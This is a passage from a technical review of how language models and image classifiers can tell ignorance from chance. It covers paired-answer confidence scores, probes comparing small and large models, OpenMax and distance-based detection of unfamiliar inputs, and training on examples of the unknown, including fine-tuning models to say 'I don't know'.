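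For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of about 0.2%. After seeing that statement as a first answer, the model raised its probability to 2.4%. The first probability divided by the second, 0.094, serves as a confidence score, and a score of 1 would mean that seeing the answer did not change its probability. If the model is calibrated on pairs of answers, the share of false statements among its responses is at most one minus the average score. The researchers sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, and the measured error rates mostly stayed within this limit. Filtering by the score also kept more responses, with fewer errors, than filtering by probability or by how many sampled answers agreed.

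Some scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were around 10,000. The extreme scores mostly followed malformed first answers, so the guarantee is weakest for the most unusual text. The training data is a larger obstacle. Ordinary text rarely contains two independent continuations of the same long passage, and the largest model in these experiments had 85 million parameters. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning instead, which would need far fewer. More recent work has strengthened the theory rather than scaling up the experiments. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026), for example, studies how well two labels per input can guarantee calibrated estimates of ignorance when there are only two classes.

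### Comparing small models with large ones

If ignorance is the uncertainty that more knowledge would remove, one can look for it by comparing a model with a more knowledgeable one. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared small and large models from the same family on the same text. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may spread its probability over several continuations, but a large one should put nearly all of it on "Sweden". After "Vänern is", both should spread their probability widely because many continuations are natural. The researchers labelled the small model's uncertainty as ignorance where the large model was almost certain, and as chance where the large model was about as uncertain as the small one.

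They then tested whether the small model alone contained enough information to predict these labels. They used tokens where its next-token distribution had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal vectors to separate the two kinds. Such a test is usually scored by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5.

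With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for the small model's own entropy. The same probe scored 0.82 on computer code without further training. The small model's internal vectors therefore separated the two kinds of uncertainty well, but the spread of its output, within that narrow range, hardly did.

The researchers made the probe's task easier than a practical one by leaving out all the intermediate cases. When they put those back, accuracy for the pair of models with 7 and 65 billion parameters fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The labels are also imperfect, since the large model has gaps too. One prompt ended "Anastas Ngjela (3 March 1934 – 2", where the next token continues the date of death. LLaMA 30B's prediction was uncertain, so the method labelled the uncertainty as chance, although someone could look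 up the date. The opposite error occurs when the large model has memorised a passage that could have continued in many ways. The probe therefore predicts whether a particular larger model's prediction would be confident, which only partly overlaps with ignorance.

### Putting an answer in the prompt

A test that needs neither paired data nor a larger model would be more useful. Asking a model the same question ten times in separate conversations does not provide one, because the answers are all samples from the same distribution and add no information beyond it. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a 2025 proof that scores from ensembles, and from methods that check whether repeated answers agree, are guaranteed to track ignorance only if there is no ambiguity. On ambiguous questions, the performance of these methods fell to nearly random.

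The second question has to include the first answer. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) describes such a method, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024. A program asks a model the same question repeatedly, adding its earlier responses to the prompt each time. It then calculates the mutual information between successive answers, which measures how much one answer helps predict the next. In the rabbit-duck example, this is zero bits if people are evenly split and one bit if the second label always matches the first. High mutual information therefore suggests ignorance, and several equally good answers should not raise it.

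Sharma and David adapted this method to computer programs, along with one based on the entropy of answers grouped by meaning. They counted two programs as the same answer if both behaved identically up to a fixed depth of checking. In one example, three correct programs from GPT-3.5 had log-probabilities between −582 and −624, while an incorrect program from a weaker model had −443, so the incorrect program was the most probable. But the weaker model's three programs behaved differently from one another, which indicated its uncertainty.

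When the system declined to answer above a set level of uncertainty, its false positive rate was 0.02%. The evidence that uncertainty correlates with correctness is less clear, because the paper describes the correlation as strong in its abstract but weak in its list of contributions. Programming tasks are also an undemanding test of whether a method separates ignorance from chance, since a well-specified task rarely has more than one correct behaviour.

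Ahdritz and colleagues tested a version of the idea on single tokens. They first trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions, some with a fixed answer that the model could memorise and others with a new random answer each time. The trained model behaved as the Beta example predicts. When the prompt already contained a question and an answer, the model moved towards that answer for fixed questions, even if that answer was wrong, and ignored it for random ones.

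For real text, they took each of the small model's most probable next tokens, added it to the prompt, inserted a marker for the start of a new document and repeated the original prompt. If the model became much more certain, they classified its uncertainty as ignorance. The AUC was 0.71 for LLaMA 7B with labels from LLaMA 30B, against 0.56 for entropy alone. For LLaMA 30B with labels from LLaMA 65B, it was only 0.61. The method also depended heavily on formatting. Without the marker between the two copies of the prompt, the AUC for LLaMA 7B fell to 0.56.

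The method failed on Pythia, another family of open models. Its AUC on Wikipedia text was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy alone. Ahdritz and colleagues found that Pythia models tend to repeat their prompts word for word. A model that always copies appears ignorant about everything, even a fair coin. Johnson and colleagues' training prevents this in principle, because copying a random answer raises the loss when the second answer is independent. But ordinary training text contains many passages in which repetition is the right continuation, so a model can learn to copy for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

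A similar error occurs when a model adopts a false answer from its prompt. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) examined questions that models answered correctly without context but got wrong after reading misleading context. The models' measured uncertainty stayed low. A test that treats any shift towards the prompt as ignorance would misclassify these models as never having known the answers.

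A more formal check is whether a model's second predictions, weighted by the probability of each first result, average to its original prediction. Under Beta(1,1), the probability of heads is 0.667 after a head and 0.333 after a tail. Each result has a probability of one half, so the average is 0.5, which matches the original prediction. Bayesian predictions always have this property, called the martingale property, because you cannot expect new evidence to move you in a particular direction. A model that starts at 0.5 but goes to 0.9 after a head and 0.3 after a tail has an average of 0.6, so its predictions contradict each other.

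Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this property in three experiments. They also found that uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* found a related weakness, which was that changing the order of the evidence affected the result. Rewording a prompt without changing its information made little difference in at least 93.8% of cases.

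*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When a model answered the same question several times in sequence, its predictions settled. On standard question-answering tests, the settled predictions were better calibrated and no less accurate. This suggests that some of the incoherence can be corrected, although better calibration alone does not show that a model has separated ignorance from chance.

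A coherent model could still be confidently wrong. If it gives a wrong date a probability of 0.99 both before and after seeing that date in the prompt, the two predictions agree and the test detects no ignorance. Johnson and colleagues' guarantee rules this out on average, but only for models that are calibrated on pairs. Ensembles can also miss ignorance. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on a mixture in which a fifth of the pictures showed house numbers. The networks did not systematically disagree more about the house numbers than about the familiar pictures. Disagreement among five networks can also add at most 2.3 bits of entropy, however strange the input. Aldomà and colleagues therefore argue that a system should model which inputs are likely as well as which labels fit them, so that it can detect an unfamiliar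 picture even when every network gives the same label a high probability.

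## Estimating an unknown class from distance to the training data

Aldomà and colleagues' advice to model which inputs are likely has a precedent in open-set recognition. A network that measured how far a picture lies from its training pictures could reject a picture of a fox even when "cat" had by far the highest logit. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax (2015) was the first method to build such a measurement into the output layer of a deep network.

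### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues, who formalised open-set recognition, defined open space risk as the risk of labelling something that lies far from all known training examples. Their definition does not specify how to measure the distance, or in which space. Comparing pixels would work badly, because two photographs of the same cat can differ in nearly every pixel. Bendale and Boult instead compare activation vectors, the lists of logits the network produces just before softmax.

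Softmax puts no limit on open space risk. Suppose all the training images of cats have a "cat" logit between 4 and 8. A picture with a "cat" logit of 50 is unlike any of them, but softmax gives it an even higher probability of being a cat. Fooling images show the same weakness in practice. Researchers make them by adjusting an image until a network is nearly certain of its class, though people usually can't recognise anything in the result.

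A simple precaution is to reject any picture whose highest class probability is below a threshold. This catches an unknown object only if the network gives no class a high probability, which Bendale and Boult found happens for a small fraction of unknown objects.

### How OpenMax works

OpenMax leaves the trained network as it is and replaces only the softmax step. The preparation takes place once, after training:

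1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training pictures that the network classified correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure how far each of those pictures lies from the mean of its class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for modelling extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main experiment).

The fitted curve turns the distance d of a new picture from the class mean into an outlier probability F(d), where τ, λ and κ are the fitted parameters:

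F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ)

The mean is a pattern of scores over all the classes. An image of a hammerhead shark, for instance, usually produces high scores for great white sharks and whales too, but not for baseballs. A fooling image may have a very high "hammerhead" score without high scores for great white sharks and whales, which puts it far from the hammerhead mean.

When a new picture arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by activation and reduces the scores of the top α classes. The class in position i keeps this share of its score:

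weight = 1 − ((α − i) / α) × F(d)

OpenMax adds up the removed amounts and uses the sum as the score of an extra class, class 0, for "unknown". It then applies softmax to all the classes, including class 0. It rejects the picture if the highest probability belongs to class 0 or is below a threshold.

The weight formula in Bendale and Boult's printed algorithm uses exp(−…) where their text calls for the Weibull cumulative probability, F(d). Taken literally, the formula would penalise pictures close to the class mean rather than distant ones, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

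The method works as intended when it uses the cumulative probability. Suppose a network trained to recognize cats, dogs and rabbits is given a picture of a fox and outputs activations of 5, 2 and 1 for those classes. OpenMax revises all three activations, and the picture is far enough from each class mean to have an outlier probability of 0.9. The weight for "cat" is 1 − (2/3 × 0.9) = 0.4, so its activation falls from 5 to 2.

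| Class | Activation | Weight | Revised activation | Softmax probability | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.936 | 0.146 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.047 | 0.080 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.054 |
| Unknown | – | – | 3.6 | – | 0.721 |

The unknown score is 3.6, with 3 from "cat" and 0.6 from "dog". If the outlier probability were lower but the same for every class, "unknown" would still have the highest score as long as that probability was above about 0.68. If it were zero, the unknown score would be 0 and "cat" would have a probability of 0.930.

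OpenMax adds an unknown class to the three animals and scores it by distance to the training data. All four probabilities add up to one, so those of the three animals add up to less than one. Normalisation itself therefore did not prevent the network from assigning probability to an unknown class.

Unlike softmax, OpenMax gives different probabilities when the same constant is added to every logit. Adding 10 to every logit for every picture would leave Euclidean distances from the class means unchanged, because the means would also rise by 10. But the fox's logits would become 15, 12 and 11, and OpenMax would give "unknown" 0.821, "rabbit" 0.166 and "cat" 0.001. The exact OpenMax probabilities therefore depend partly on a constant that the training loss does not determine.

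Bendale and Boult prove that thresholding the OpenMax probability limits open space risk. Their proof concerns distance between activation vectors, so it does not cover an unknown object whose activations resemble those of a known class.

### Results on ImageNet

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet 2012 competition. The test set had 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 categories that the organisers had dropped after 2010, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold (4.3% of the test set) and 9,847 more than the unmodified network (12.3%).

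The unmodified network cannot reject anything, so it gets all 30,000 unwanted images wrong. The net gain of 9,847 is about a third of that. Half of the unwanted images were fooling images, which OpenMax rejected very well, so the overall figures probably overstate its benefit for photographs of ordinary unknown objects.

The method also needs some examples of unknowns. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing its settings with a sample of pictures from unknown classes, because the right balance between rejecting unknown pictures and keeping valid ones depends on what the network will be shown. For example, fitting the Weibull curve to more distances rejected more of both.

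OpenMax usually fails on unknown classes that are close to known ones. A new species of shark can produce nearly the same activations as a familiar species, so its distance from that species' mean is small. OpenMax also tends to miss adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them, when the wrong class resembles the true one. It rejected an image of a hammerhead altered to be classified as a "scuba diver", but Bendale and Boult expect it to miss one altered to be classified as a "great white shark".

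OpenMax also rejects some valid pictures, especially those with several objects. One ImageNet photograph labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also contained a jeep. OpenMax rejected the "agama" label for the whole picture, but it accepted both objects when the researchers cropped them separately.

### Better classifiers

Later work questioned how much of the problem required a special output layer. Vaze and colleagues compared networks on standard open-set tests and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and the ability to separate known from unknown classes. They then improved a small network's ordinary training, mainly by training it for longer and altering the training images in more varied ways.

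The table shows AUCs for separating known pictures from unknown ones. All four rows use the same network design. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, six of them known. TinyImageNet has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones.

| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability, earlier training | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.577 |
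| OpenMax, earlier training | 0.981 | 0.894 | 0.695 | 0.576 |
| Highest softmax probability, improved training | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.827 |
| Highest logit, improved training | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.830 |

OpenMax barely improved on softmax when both used the earlier training, while better training alone raised the TinyImageNet result by 0.25. The comparison does not include OpenMax with the better training, so it does not show how much OpenMax would add to a good classifier.

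Using the highest logit instead of the highest probability helped a little more. Vaze and colleagues explain this by the length of the vectors that the network computes before its last layer. Longer vectors lower the loss on pictures the network classifies correctly, so training lengthens them, but vectors for difficult pictures stay shorter. Unknown objects tend to resemble difficult pictures, and their logits are therefore smaller. In these tests, the size of the scores did carry information about unfamiliarity that softmax removes. (Energy scores, a related method, combine all the logits instead of taking the highest.)

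Good classifiers are also worse at detecting unknown classes that resemble known ones. On a test with bird species, the highest logit had an AUC of 0.883 for detecting unknown species that looked unlike the known ones and 0.793 for those that looked similar.

Some successors to OpenMax do not use class means. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) fits the Weibull curve to the scores that pictures of a class receive for all the other classes. For a picture of a cat, it uses the "dog" and "rabbit" scores. With K classes, each picture provides K − 1 scores instead of one distance, which makes the fit more stable when data are scarce. MetaMax also calculates the unknown score from the runner-up classes only.

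MetaMax beat OpenMax and the unmodified classifier on two network designs. On a third, it reached an AUC of 0.938 on CIFAR-10 and 0.846 on TinyImageNet. These results are close to the 0.936 and 0.830 that Vaze and colleagues got with the highest logit, although the networks differed.

### Class means for tokens

Applying OpenMax directly to a language model would require a mean activation vector for every token. Pictures of cats share visual features, but the texts that precede a token may have little in common. "Sweden" can follow "Vänern is the largest lake in" or "The band ABBA came from", and "the" can follow almost anything. An average over such varied contexts would be a poor reference point.

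Applying OpenMax to a language model also raises practical problems. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each activation vector has 100,000 entries, so storing one mean vector per token would take ten billion numbers. The model's internal vectors typically have a few thousand entries, so using them instead would greatly reduce this total. But OpenMax computes each mean from correctly classified examples, and a rare token may hardly ever rank first, even where it is the actual next token, which would leave few examples for computing its mean.

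Even with a good mean for each token, distance to the mean would probably not detect a fact the model hasn't learned. If a model wrongly writes that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July, the context before "July" looks like thousands of sentences with correct dates, so its vector should lie close to the mean for "July".

Researchers have tried coarser replacements for the class mean. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average a model's internal vectors over a whole text and describe all the training texts with a single Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. They fit one Gaussian to the inputs and another to the reference outputs. For a new text with vector x, they calculate the Mahalanobis distance from the training mean μ:

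distance = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the training vectors vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the vectors vary less. Suppose the vectors have two independent entries, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 gives a distance of 25 in the first entry but 0.25 in the second.

Ren and colleagues also use a relative version, which subtracts the new text's distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general web text. A positive result means the new text fits the general web better than the training domain.

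### Detecting unfamiliar documents

The researchers tested these distances on a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. They gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat conversations, and compared the distances with the perplexity of the model's summaries. The results below are AUCs for separating each source from BBC articles.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat conversations |
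|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Distance of the summary | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing at identifying CNN and Daily Mail articles as unfamiliar, because the model was on average more confident about them than about BBC articles. One of the model's typical failures on CNN articles was to write "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. Distance to the training data identified the unfamiliar articles well, so this part of the vision approach carries over to text.

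The relative distance of the input worked less consistently in translation. For a model that translated English into French, this distance had an AUC of 0.957 for texts from the Koran but only 0.389 for legal texts. The legal texts shared more of their words with the training data than any other test set did, which may explain why every method failed on them.

A model can still give a good answer when a document is unfamiliar, so Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate the summaries. They compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. On BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity but only 0.053 for the relative distance of the summary. When they pooled articles from all the sources, the correlation was 0.385 for distance, 0.300 for perplexity, and 0.422 for a combination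 of perplexity with input and output distances.

Distance therefore helped mainly when some documents were unfamiliar, and it hardly indicated which summaries of familiar documents were poor. Ren and colleagues liken perplexity to a measure of chance and distance to a measure of ignorance. That comparison overstates what distance measures if ignorance includes facts that a model failed to learn within a familiar domain.

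### An output layer that uses nearby examples

Comparing a new input with individual examples also avoids the use of class means. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) does this for models that process both images and text. It stores internal vectors from normal text generation and measures a new vector's average distance from its nearest neighbours among them. But the stored vectors can come from wrong answers as well as right ones, so closeness to them shows only that the model is in a usual state.

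Schmaltz uses neighbours with known labels and puts the result into the output layer itself. A small additional network compresses the language model's internal vectors and produces a logit z for each class. The output layer then replaces softmax with this formula:

probability of class i = (2 + q)^(d × zᵢ) / sum of (2 + q)^(d × z) over all classes

The similarity measure q is the number of consecutive training examples, starting from the nearest, that the network classified correctly and with the same label it gave the new input. The distance measure d ranges from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 when the nearest training example is very close, and 0 when that example is farther away than any distance seen in a separate set of labelled data.

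For example, suppose the logits are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If q is 8 and d is 1, "yes" gets a probability of 0.990. If d falls to 0.5, "yes" gets 0.909, and if d is 0, both answers get 0.5. If d is 1 but there are no matching neighbours (q = 0), "yes" gets 0.8.

Schmaltz tested the layer on yes-or-no questions with Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Schmaltz trained one version to classify whether film reviews were positive and tested it on 4,750 short social media posts. A second version was trained to classify whether simple factual statements were true and tested on 245 statements produced by a different process from the training statements. The system accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.95.

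| Output layer | Posts accepted | Accuracy on accepted posts | Statements accepted | Accuracy on accepted statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on the original model | 96% | 78% | 97% | 84% |
| Softmax on an additional network | 9% | 85% | 41% | 87% |
| Similarity, distance and logits | 2% | 99% | 16% | 97% |

Only the new layer's accepted answers were as accurate as the threshold implied. However, the layer rejected nearly all the posts, even though its most probable answers were correct for 88% of them. The layer detected that the posts were unlike film reviews, but most of them were still easy to judge.

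The layer also represents ignorance as a uniform distribution, so with two possible answers it gives the same 50/50 prediction as for a fair coin. A user would have to look at d to tell the two cases apart. In a model that generates free text, d = 0 would make every token in the vocabulary equally likely, and sampling would produce gibberish. Such a model would have to use a low d as a signal to stop or abstain, but Schmaltz's experiments cover only classification.

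### Distance and missing facts

Distance from the training data might still help detect factual errors if models made most of them on unusual prompts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that factual accuracy falls sharply for people and things that rarely appear in the training text. An obscure name could produce an unusual internal vector, but averaging the vectors over the whole question may hide its effect.

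In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tried to keep more of this information by measuring the Mahalanobis distance of each generated token. They calculated one mean per layer, not one per token in the vocabulary. As in OpenMax, they used only correct examples for the mean, in this case tokens from answers that were right or of good quality. They averaged each layer's distances over the answer and trained a linear regression to combine these averages into one uncertainty score.

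The evaluation of each score rejected answers in order of uncertainty and measured how much the remaining ones improved. The result is scaled so that 1 matches rejecting the worst answers first and 0 matches rejecting at random. Older methods that use one average vector per text mostly had results close to zero or below. The token-level scores did better, and calculating the mean from only good answers raised their results by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets.

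The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. TriviaQA has short factual questions, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. The distance score is the relative version, and sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer.

| Score | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.687 | 0.405 | 0.380 |
| Token-level distance | 0.394 | 0.504 | 0.606 |
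| Both | 0.702 | 0.816 | 0.642 |

Distance was useful for exam questions and arithmetic, but much worse than sequence probability on TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall in the table. Adding distance to sequence probability improved the TriviaQA result by only 0.015. The regression also learns from answers marked right or wrong, so its output partly reflects trained error detection, not just distance from familiar text. Training it on other datasets lowered the combined score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 0.353 to 0.122. Sequence probability, which needs no training, scored 0.277.

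Distance did worse in a broader comparison. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty measures on three language models and four tasks. The tasks included short factual questions and questions about things that do not exist. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. A third density method was among the five worst in seven.

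Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer need not look unusual, because the model generates it the same way as a true one. The three models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the ranking might differ for current models. But their explanation does not depend on model size, since a larger model also generates its errors the same way it generates other text.

A trained classifier might extract more from a model's internal vectors than distance does. The probe of Ahdritz and colleagues did far better than entropy alone, but entropy is a weak baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a stronger detector by combining the information available from a model's output, then added the internal vectors. This addition raised the AUC for detecting errors by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions but by only about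 0.004, almost nothing, on open-ended ones.

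## Training on examples of the unknown

OpenMax learns from pictures of known classes and rejects whatever lies far from them. Another way to build an open-set classifier is to train it on examples of things it should reject. Developers could also train a cat-and-dog classifier on pictures of foxes, horses and teapots, in the hope that it will later reject a picture of a lizard.

### The background class

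The simplest version adds a background class to the outputs and trains it with cross-entropy like any other class. Object detectors commonly work this way, because many of the image regions they classify contain nothing of interest.

Dhamija and colleagues trace the idea to a change that Matan and colleagues made to softmax in 1990. It adds a constant, exp(α), to the sum that softmax divides by:

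pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(α) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The probabilities of the known classes then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of "none of the above". This remainder depends on the size of the logits. With α set to 0, logits of 2, 1 and 0 leave 0.083 for "none of the above", while logits of −2, −3 and −4 leave 0.831. Ordinary softmax gives the same three probabilities in both cases. With a background class, the network computes a separate value of α for each input.

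The method assumes that the background examples resemble the unknown inputs the network will receive later, but training doesn't guarantee this. Dhamija and colleagues point out that the assumption holds in most academic object-detection datasets because of how they are built, but not in the real world, where the variety of unwanted inputs is nearly infinite. A background class also requires the network to map all unwanted inputs to one region of its internal space. If dogs are a known class and foxes and teapots are background, the network must group foxes with teapots, even though a fox has more in common with a dog.

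Background examples also usually outnumber those of any single known class, so *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) weights the classes in the loss to balance them.

### Two other loss functions

Dhamija and colleagues proposed two methods that use background examples without an extra output. The Entropic Open-Set loss trains the network to give every known class the same probability when it sees a background picture. For n known classes, the loss is:

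- for a picture of known class c: −log p_c
- for a background picture: −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n

Suppose a picture of a fox is a background example for the three-animal network, and its logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "rabbit". The loss is the average of the three cross-entropy losses, 1.408. The loss is lowest, at 1.099, when each animal has a probability of one third. Training therefore pushes the "cat" logit down by 0.332 and the "dog" and "rabbit" logits up by 0.089 and 0.243. At test time, the system rejects any picture whose highest probability is below a threshold.

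The Objectosphere loss adds a penalty that depends on the length of the feature vector F, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits:

- for a picture of a known class: λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- for a background picture: λ × ‖F‖²

The penalty pushes the vectors of known pictures to a length of at least ξ and shrinks those of background pictures towards zero. λ controls the strength of the penalty. If the last layer has no constant terms, a vector of zeros makes every logit zero, so all classes get the same probability.

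An ordinary network trained only on digits already produces shorter vectors for unfamiliar inputs. The average length was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters, which the network had never seen. With the Entropic Open-Set loss the averages were 50 and 1.5, and with the Objectosphere loss they were 77 and 2.2. Dhamija and colleagues also tried multiplying each probability by the vector length before applying the threshold, which restores some of the information about size that softmax removes.

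### Results with similar and dissimilar unknowns

To compare the methods, Dhamija and colleagues set the threshold so that the network accepted only one in 1,000 unknown pictures as a known class. They then measured the share of known pictures that the network accepted and labelled correctly.

The researchers used handwritten letters as background examples when training the digit network. They trained a second network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and its background examples came from half of the categories in CIFAR-100, a related set of small photographs. They tested this second network on the other half of the categories and on photographs of house numbers.

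| Method | Digits, tested with Devanagari | Digits, tested with photographs | CIFAR-10, tested with other CIFAR-100 categories | CIFAR-10, tested with house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no background examples | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Background class | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Objectosphere | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Scaled Objectosphere | – | – | 0.26 | 0.39 |

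The zero for softmax means that a threshold high enough to reject 99.9% of the Devanagari characters also rejected every digit. The gap was much smaller when the limit allowed one unknown character in ten to be accepted, with softmax scoring 0.90 and Objectosphere 0.98.

The benefit was much smaller for CIFAR-10, partly because the background examples were less relevant to some of the tests. Letters and Devanagari characters are both made of pen strokes, but photographs of animals and objects have little in common with house numbers. The Entropic Open-Set loss scored more than twice as high as softmax on the other CIFAR-100 categories, which resembled its background examples, but did worse than softmax on house numbers.

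The number of entries in the feature vector may matter too. The Entropic Open-Set loss requires equal logits, but a long vector can also produce equal logits if it points in a direction the last layer ignores. A small change to such a vector can make the network confident. The digit network's vectors had only two entries, which made this unlikely, while the CIFAR-10 network's had 1,024. This would help explain why the scaled version, which uses vector length directly, did best on CIFAR-10.

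### Choosing the background examples

Dhamija and colleagues also found that training the digit network to reject letters made it reject photographs too, but training it to reject photographs did not make it reject letters. A network can tell photographs from digits by crude features such as texture, which don't distinguish letters from digits. To tell letters from digits, it has to learn the shapes of the digits more exactly, and photographs don't match those shapes either. Machine-learning researchers use the term "hard negatives" for examples that closely resemble a known class but don't belong to it, as letters do here.

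Outlier exposure uses a broader collection of background examples. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = average loss on normal examples + λ × average loss on outliers

For a classifier, the outlier term can be the cross-entropy between the network's output and equal probabilities for all classes, the same target as in the Entropic Open-Set loss. The paper reports that what the network learns from these outliers generalises to kinds of outlier it has not seen. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) ranks the possible sources of outliers by how informative they are. True examples of the anomalies are best, followed by real images or English text from elsewhere, and then by artificial examples such as random pixels or random words.

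Training on hard negatives can reduce accuracy on the known classes. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found that the Entropic Open-Set loss performed better than a background class throughout, but it noticeably reduced accuracy on the known classes when the background pictures were extremely similar to them. The comparison gave background pictures full weight under the Entropic Open-Set loss and reduced weight under the background class, so a weight in between might have preserved some of that accuracy.

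### From pictures to questions

A language model's training target for unknowns has to be a particular output, such as the sentence "I don't know" or a special [IDK] token, because equal probabilities over its whole vocabulary would produce gibberish. This makes the method closer to training a background class than to using the Entropic Open-Set loss.

Choosing the examples is also harder for language models. A letter is a valid non-digit example for any digit classifier, but whether a question is unknown depends on what a particular model has learned. Someone preparing training data therefore has to test the model on the questions first, and the resulting labels may be wrong for another model.

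Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 12 answers to each TriviaQA question and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model:

- One copy learned the correct answer to every question.
- Another learned "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and the correct answer for the rest.
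- A control copy learned "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random.

On new questions, the copy trained only on correct answers made more errors as the questions became less familiar. The copy trained with unfamiliar questions relabelled "I don't know" output that phrase more often instead. The control copy output it about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the effect depended on which questions had that label rather than how many.

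Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a model has little stored knowledge connecting an unfamiliar question to its answer, so the easiest way to lower the loss in training is to learn which answers are common among unfamiliar questions in general. The model then gives what they call a "blind guess", which is a plausible name or date if the training answers to unfamiliar questions are names and dates, or "I don't know" if those answers are all "I don't know".

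A multiple-choice experiment supports this account. When the target answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, predictions for new unfamiliar questions moved towards the same split. When the targets were spread evenly over A to D, the predictions approached equal probabilities, much as they would under the Entropic Open-Set loss. The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning, where models learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions if abstaining earned a higher reward than a wrong answer, and to guess if the two earned the same reward.

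Replacing a long answer with "I don't know" can discard correct information, because a model may have learned half of the facts in a biography. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second network that scores answers, in this case by how many of their facts are true. A reward model may also give high scores to false statements about unfamiliar subjects. Training it on answers sampled from Llama 2 reduced this problem. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give low scores there. The share of true facts in biographies was 0.47 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.53 with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 0.64 with one trained on Llama 2's own answers. For film and book plots, the shares were 0.45, 0.54 and 0.80.

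### Matching the training answers to the model's knowledge

The training answers to questions that a model should not refuse also matter. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrote a set of training conversations so that the answers contained only facts the base model could recall. For each claim, they asked the base model five questions and sampled two answers to each. They kept the claim if at least two questions produced an answer supporting it and at most two produced an answer contradicting it. Another model then rewrote the response without the rejected claims, or as a refusal if too little was left.

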